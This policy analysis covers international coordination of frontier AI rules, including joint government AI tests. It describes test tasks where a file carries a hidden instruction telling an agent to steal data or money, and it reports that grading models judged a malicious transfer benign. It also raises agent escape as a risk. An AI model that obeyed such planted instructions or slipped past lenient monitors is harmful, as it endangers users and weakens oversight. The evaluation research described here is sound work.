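The reports cover how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, manages AI internally and labels AI-generated content, among other subjects. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, much as their safety frameworks do. Companies with consumer products tended to publish model cards, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations used them. Several participants said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive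 staff.

The reports are less useful to outsiders. The OECD publishes them without checking them, so a reader can't tell whether a company does what it describes. The first version used such a broad definition of advanced AI that it was hard to compare a frontier developer with a small team adapting someone else's model. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honest companies. They may be right, but without rankings or checks, a company has little to lose by reporting selectively.

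The second version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, which should make comparisons easier. It also covers AI agents. However, its main aim is to attract small and medium-sized firms, most of which will never train a frontier model.

The OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, and neither the EU nor the three US states accept one in place of the documents they require. The closest link to domestic rules is in Japan, where voluntary AI guidelines must follow the spirit of international norms.

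### The network of AI institutes

Government testing institutes cooperate on narrower, more technical questions. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

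The American and British institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's mandate changed too. Members now concentrate on measuring what a model does. They can agree on how to do this without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, which makes cooperation easier for an American government that opposes heavy regulation.

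The United States also uses the network to promote its own methods. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. It also said that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft practices for benchmark tests. A national draft can therefore influence testing abroad before any international standards committee has voted on it.

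By November 2026 the network had published three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Open and closed models, all anonymised |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking |
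| Main lesson | Laboratories need to align their methods | Translation and grading involve subjective judgements | Small details of the test setup matter |

The first two columns draw largely on a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

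### What the third joint test found

The third test is the largest so far. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one led by Singapore and the other by Britain.

Singapore's strand tested two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous. For example, an agent might have to email someone when several contacts had the same name. The safe response was usually to ask for clarification. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real damage.

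The larger model passed at most 57% of the tasks in any language, and the smaller one at most 35%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports pass rates of up to 99% in an earlier test of ordinary chat, although that test used different models and tasks. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or, in some cases, couldn't operate the tools.

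Two other models graded the agents' work, and native speakers then checked it. The graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, usually because they were more lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The humans recognised this as malicious, but the grading models classed it as benign. A laboratory that relied on automatic grading could therefore report that an agent was safer than human reviewers of the same transcripts would find it.

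In the other strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking exercises. They began with the same settings and ten attempts per task. Each laboratory then changed different settings, so the results show more about the effects of those settings than about differences between the laboratories.

One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it above 0.85 made Model E worse at hacking but hardly affected Model F. (UK AISI's web summary swaps the two models.) Letting the agents process 5 million tokens of text instead of 2.5 million produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so a badly built test could make a model look less capable than it is.

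Results varied even when the settings were identical. On the easier of the two benchmarks, Model F had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing in others. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of those tasks, two laboratories that tried every task once would get different results on more than a quarter of the benchmark. Their average scores would be closer, but a regulator who needed to know whether a model could carry out a particular attack might get opposite answers from them.

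Differences in settings are also a practical problem for mutual recognition. If two governments accept each other's laboratories without agreeing on settings, a developer could send its model to the laboratory whose method gives the more favourable score.

### Who can repeat a joint test?

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results, but there is no record of it running a model. The AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. The United States did not take part in the third test, although the laboratories used CAISI's version of one of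 the hacking benchmarks.

The tests have not changed any law, and a good score does not entitle a developer to anything. Their main regulatory value may be the experience they give the AI Office, which can order its own evaluations of frontier models. The tests have covered fraud, leaks and hacking, but the published ones have not examined whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control.

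### The summits after Seoul

The early summits influenced frontier rules the most. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made the safety commitments that later laws resemble, and governments agreed to the cooperation that led to the network of institutes. China had signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier but did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mainly about investment and access to AI. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, for partly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and had too little on national security.

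The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi declaration in February 2026. It was easier to sign because its initiatives were voluntary and focused largely on spreading the benefits of AI. Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration imposed any duty on frontier developers.

### The UN and Chinese proposals

The UN has the widest membership of these forums. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is meant to summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities without telling governments what to do, and it does not cover military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could give governments a shared account of the evidence, but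 it has no power to inspect a model or demand information from a developer.

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could have its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises access to AI for developing countries as well as common rules. China would have a leading role in the organisation, and Washington would not control it. However, China has not made its own filing system depend on the organisation's decisions.

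US and Chinese officials also met directly in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant promise about military AI, but it did not affect commercial models. None of the frontier AI rules in force in either country by early December 2026 came from an agreement between them.

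### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 is smaller than the UN and includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Its technology ministers issued a statement in September 2026, while the United States held the G20 presidency. Such statements are political and leave legislation to each member.

Britain wants to use its own presidency in 2027 to seek a more specific agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the prime minister's office, the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

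Almost every government could accept the general principle of human control, and China's leaders already use similar language. Incident disclosure and independent checks would be harder to agree on, because domestic laws differ most in these areas, but a compact could also do the most good there. For example, if California, New York and Illinois adopted a shared definition of an incident that covered an agent's escape even when nobody was hurt, it would fill a gap in their laws.

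The plan has not changed British law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The compact's first effect in Britain may therefore be to delay binding rules.

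## What stands in the way of international alignment?

The main obstacles to aligning frontier AI rules are political and legal, though unreliable tests add to them. The hardest to remove are the rivalry between the United States and China and the lack of a good way for countries to check on each other. Trade conflict, secrecy and antitrust law are also obstacles, but governments have dealt with similar problems in other industries.

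### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China might both be safer if both were careful, but neither wants to slow down first because doing so is riskier when the other may not follow. American developers lead, so US officials fear that joint restraint would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Chinese officials have reason to fear that limits agreed now would lock in the American lead while export controls keep the best chips out of China.

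President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has less to lose from Xi's position, because common limits would restrict the leading country most.

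Chip controls make trust harder to build. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow China's most capable AI work. Chinese officials are therefore negotiating AI safety with a government that openly tries to hold back their country's AI. The policy has also changed repeatedly. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, said in July that sales could resume, and in December agreed to sales of the stronger H200. It then tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting left the chip disputes unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the new curbs could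 test the détente.

Washington could offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, but that would give its rival more computing power before anyone knew whether the inspections worked.

Disputes about other subjects can also stop safety talks. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI risks two months earlier, and they announced no second round before President Biden left office.

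### Trade conflict between Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration treats the EU's digital laws as barriers to American companies. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. "Commerce" includes services and investment (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*), so Section 301 can apply to almost any rule that costs an American technology company money.

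In April 2025 the US government wrote to the European Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the Code three months later anyway. That August the two sides promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for using telecoms networks, which American platforms had opposed, and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It did not agree to change its laws on AI or online platforms.

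The conflict resumed in December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States. Breton was the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it.

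In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The EU held its position (China Daily, 2026, *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats*). In July American lawmakers urged Trump to investigate the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day Trump said that the United States would open a Section 301 investigation and that he expected high tariffs to follow soon (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

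All the threats since December 2025 were about platforms and taxes, not the AI Act's duties for frontier developers, and there is little evidence that they weakened those duties. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule, nine days after Trump's announcement, and began to use them. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems that summer, but said this was because standards and national authorities were not ready. Threats have worked better against smaller economies. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

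A harder test would come if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic. Washington could respond as it did to the Google fine, and a trade expert quoted by 冯 pointed out that European exporters with no direct link to technology could bear the cost of the tariffs. French winemakers, whom Trump threatened in June over France's digital tax, would then have a reason to lobby against enforcing the AI Act.

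The EU and the United States set one useful precedent in their August 2025 statement, when they said they intended to recognise each other's standards for cars. A similar agreement on test reports for AI models would be easier for the EU to accept than a demand to soften the AI Act, because the Commission could still decide which risks were unacceptable and fine companies that broke the law.

### Laws with different aims

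The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces the differences between EU, US and Chinese rules to each jurisdiction's values, industries and institutions. The EU starts from fundamental rights, the US federal government favours company-led innovation, and China tries to combine development with social stability. The US state laws add a narrower aim, preventing catastrophic harm.

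A common standard would not have to serve all these aims.

| Aim | Where it appears | Could a common standard leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control | EU and three US states, and mostly as guidance in China | No, these are the risks the governments share |
| Protect fundamental rights and prevent discrimination | EU, and partly South Korea | Yes, with separate tests for the places that require them |
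| Prevent harmful manipulation | EU's Code of Practice | Yes, but developers would still have to test for it in the EU |
| Control political content | China | Yes, and democracies would insist on it |
| Label AI-generated content | EU, China, South Korea and India | Yes, because labelling needs its own technical standards |

China's political tests are the easiest to separate, because a model's answers about Chinese history have no bearing on whether it can attack a power grid. The EU's concerns overlap more with the shared risks. A model that is good at deceiving people could manipulate voters, and it could also persuade an employee to hand over a password. Testers would need to decide which of these belongs in the common part.

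Governments would also have to keep their different definitions of serious harm out of the standard. The EU and the US states could still use the same measurement of how often a model completes a cyberattack.

Even so, some governments may reject a standard whose text they find acceptable because they see it as a rival's instrument. According to the University of Turku, all three powers increasingly use their regulatory models to gain influence abroad.

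### Secret tests

A security agency has good reason to tell few people how a model can break into power stations. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the benchmarks for cyberattacks and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" are classified, so a foreign regulator cannot repeat those tests and may never see the results.

The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting shared classified information since 2007, but it does not oblige either side to share anything, and the government that supplies the information normally controls how the recipient uses it. The European Commission would struggle to use a classified test result as evidence, because a developer has the right to reply before the Commission fines it. If the case depended on that result, the Commission might have to reveal it or drop that part of the case. It could more easily treat an American warning as a reason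 to run its own tests on the model.

It is hard to tell how far secrecy has already slowed cooperation. The US government has not published its testing framework, so outsiders do not know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The AI Office had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, but classification may not have been the reason.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Drug regulators needed a similar arrangement. In 2017 the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration signed a commitment that let the agency share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, and later that year they began recognising each other's inspections.

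To test AI models for dangerous capabilities, governments could publish a common method, keep their own tasks secret and exchange only scores. This would protect the most sensitive details, but each government would have to trust that the others' tasks were hard enough.

### No federal law to align with

The European Commission can negotiate for the EU, but no American agency has comparable rules to offer in return. CAISI tests models only when their developers agree, and it cannot promise that a developer will follow an international standard. California, New York and Illinois have binding rules, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for other binding agreements with foreign governments. A federal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. A president can make some agreements alone, but the next president can usually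 withdraw from them.

US states can still coordinate informally with foreign governments. California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014 by writing compatible rules and accepting each other's permits. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that California was interfering in foreign policy, and lost in a federal district court in 2020. California's legislature could similarly let AI developers file the EU's model report in place of some state documents. The second Trump administration would probably sue, since it already wants to override state AI laws.

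### Antitrust law and agreements between firms

Developers could agree on common practices faster than governments could, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Publishing a shared method for testing what models know about bioweapons is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because customers would have to wait for better products.

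A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 will test how far companies can go in cooperating to slow AI development. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging such cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcomed it that day. Four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent subscribers across the country and argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what customers pay for.

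The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Public statements made on the same day are weak evidence unless private messages or later conduct support them. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, while Altman said companies did not need to wait for one.

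*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described one attempt to give AI companies an antitrust exemption, but it faces strong opposition. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

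Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. One thought a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

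One expert cited a 1978 US Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected that defence. If AI companies agreed to delay their models for safety reasons, a court could reject their defence too.

Guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because a business review letter does not stop customers from suing. Customers who win an antitrust case can receive three times their losses. Guidance would still help companies that mainly worry about government enforcement. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include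 safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that antitrust risk may deter AI companies even from joint safety tests and information sharing that clearly benefit the public. The leading American developers still publish shared methods through the Frontier Model Forum. The risk is greater when companies agree on common limits on training or release, and an American exemption would not protect them from EU competition law. Limits set by governments would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with their competitors.

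### Treaties are slow and hard to verify

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, lost most of its value as a test in about 18 months, so a treaty that specified it could have been out of date before it took effect.

Governments can avoid this by keeping technical details out of a treaty's main text. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, member states can tighten the timetable for chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty could let experts update its tests and thresholds in the same way, although states would have to accept changes they had voted against.

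Compliance with AI rules is harder to check than compliance with limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a model is a file that a developer can copy or hide. Inspectors could count chips instead, since large data centres are hard to conceal, but that shows only how much computing a country could do. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, so a training run of that size could start and finish between monthly inspections.

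Monitoring equipment inside data centres could record large training runs, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it and that it did not reveal commercial or military secrets. The equipment would also miss a small model that had gained dangerous abilities through distillation, and would not show which safeguards a developer used.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, shows the danger of relying on promises. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. Governments later negotiated inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' confidential information. Frontier AI developers would probably raise the same objection to inspections of their own work.

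### Would regional coalitions work better?

*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a September 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that regional groups can agree faster because they have fewer and more similar members. It proposes making AI rules a condition of access to trade. Singapore and Australia already have a digital trade agreement that combines cooperation on AI with binding rules on data flows. The essay suggests extending that approach to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that also includes Britain, and notes that ASEAN is preparing a digital economy treaty with provisions on AI.

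The essay uses the AI Act as its example of a region acting quickly, but the EU has a parliament that passes binding laws and a court that can enforce them, while ASEAN works by consensus. An earlier Lowy Institute essay says ASEAN has limited enforcement powers, and the institute's *In Manila, the Quad must work for ASEAN, not around it* describes it as slow compared with smaller groups of states. However, ASEAN members Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted quickly on their own, each banning the chatbot Grok because people used it to make deepfakes.

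Trade access would give less leverage over frontier developers, because most are American or Chinese and would not be breaking any promise made by their own governments. A regional group could block their products, but it would then risk the same tariff threats as the EU. The CPTPP also stops members from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. It is unclear whether this rule covers model weights, so members would need to clarify it before making deep access to a model a condition of market entry.

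Evidence of interest in this route extends beyond the Pacific. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a Cambridge study of 327 policy documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, finds a "third path" outside great-power rivalry. However, policy documents show what governments say they want rather than what they enforce, and both APEC and the G20 include the United States and China. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies are gaining leverage because they can set conditions for companies operating within their borders.

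Regional agreements therefore look more promising for deepfakes, labels and incidents involving products in use than for tests of weapons knowledge. They could also create new differences between regions. The Lowy Institute essay acknowledges this risk and proposes shared technical benchmarks and standards that work across regions.

### Agreement among allies first

Amodei wants a global coalition of democracies to lead AI development and keep critical supply chains among allies. Such countries already share intelligence, and many of their testing institutes work together, so they could begin by accepting each other's evaluators. The Lowy Institute essay asks which countries the coalition would admit, and whether Türkiye and India would be among them. Governments could avoid that argument by setting technical conditions for membership, such as a competent testing institute and rules that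 protect confidential information.

Drug regulation offers some support for starting with a small group. Europe, Japan and the United States began writing common guidelines in 1990, and China's regulator joined them in 2017. But the founding members wanted similar rules. Today the United States and the EU are in open conflict over digital regulation, and the American export order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 cut off allies as well as rivals.

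An alliance would also leave out the developers of many widely used open-weight models. If its members required strict tests but people could still download an untested Chinese model with similar abilities, the tests would reduce risk less than supporters hoped. The alliance could apply its rules to companies that offer such models in its markets, but it could not stop individuals from running copies at home.

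### A narrow agreement between the United States and China

Trump and Xi have begun to discuss a few severe risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Analysts told ABC News that the two countries face a common danger but are still competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In Shenzhen two months later, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying they had an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

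A rule requiring human control over drone strikes would be hard to verify, because an outsider can see that a drone has fired but not whether a person approved the shot or merely pressed a button because the software recommended it. Such a rule also wouldn't cover commercial models.

The two governments could more easily agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes and attacks computers in the other country. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972, which set rules for naval ships that came close to each other without limiting the size of either navy. Each side could see how the other's ships behaved, but the victim of an AI attack may not know who caused it. A prompt warning would therefore be valuable, but a false denial could go undetected for a while.

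Both governments also have an interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. They could agree that developers should test whether a model can help make such weapons before releasing it, without exchanging the test questions or limiting how fast either country develops AI. China would have to add such a test to its rules, because its current standard for chatbots does not require one.

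A warning system would require changes in the United States too. No federal law requires developers to report an escaped agent, and the three state laws may not apply if nobody is hurt. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about an attack but learn of it too late to give the warning.
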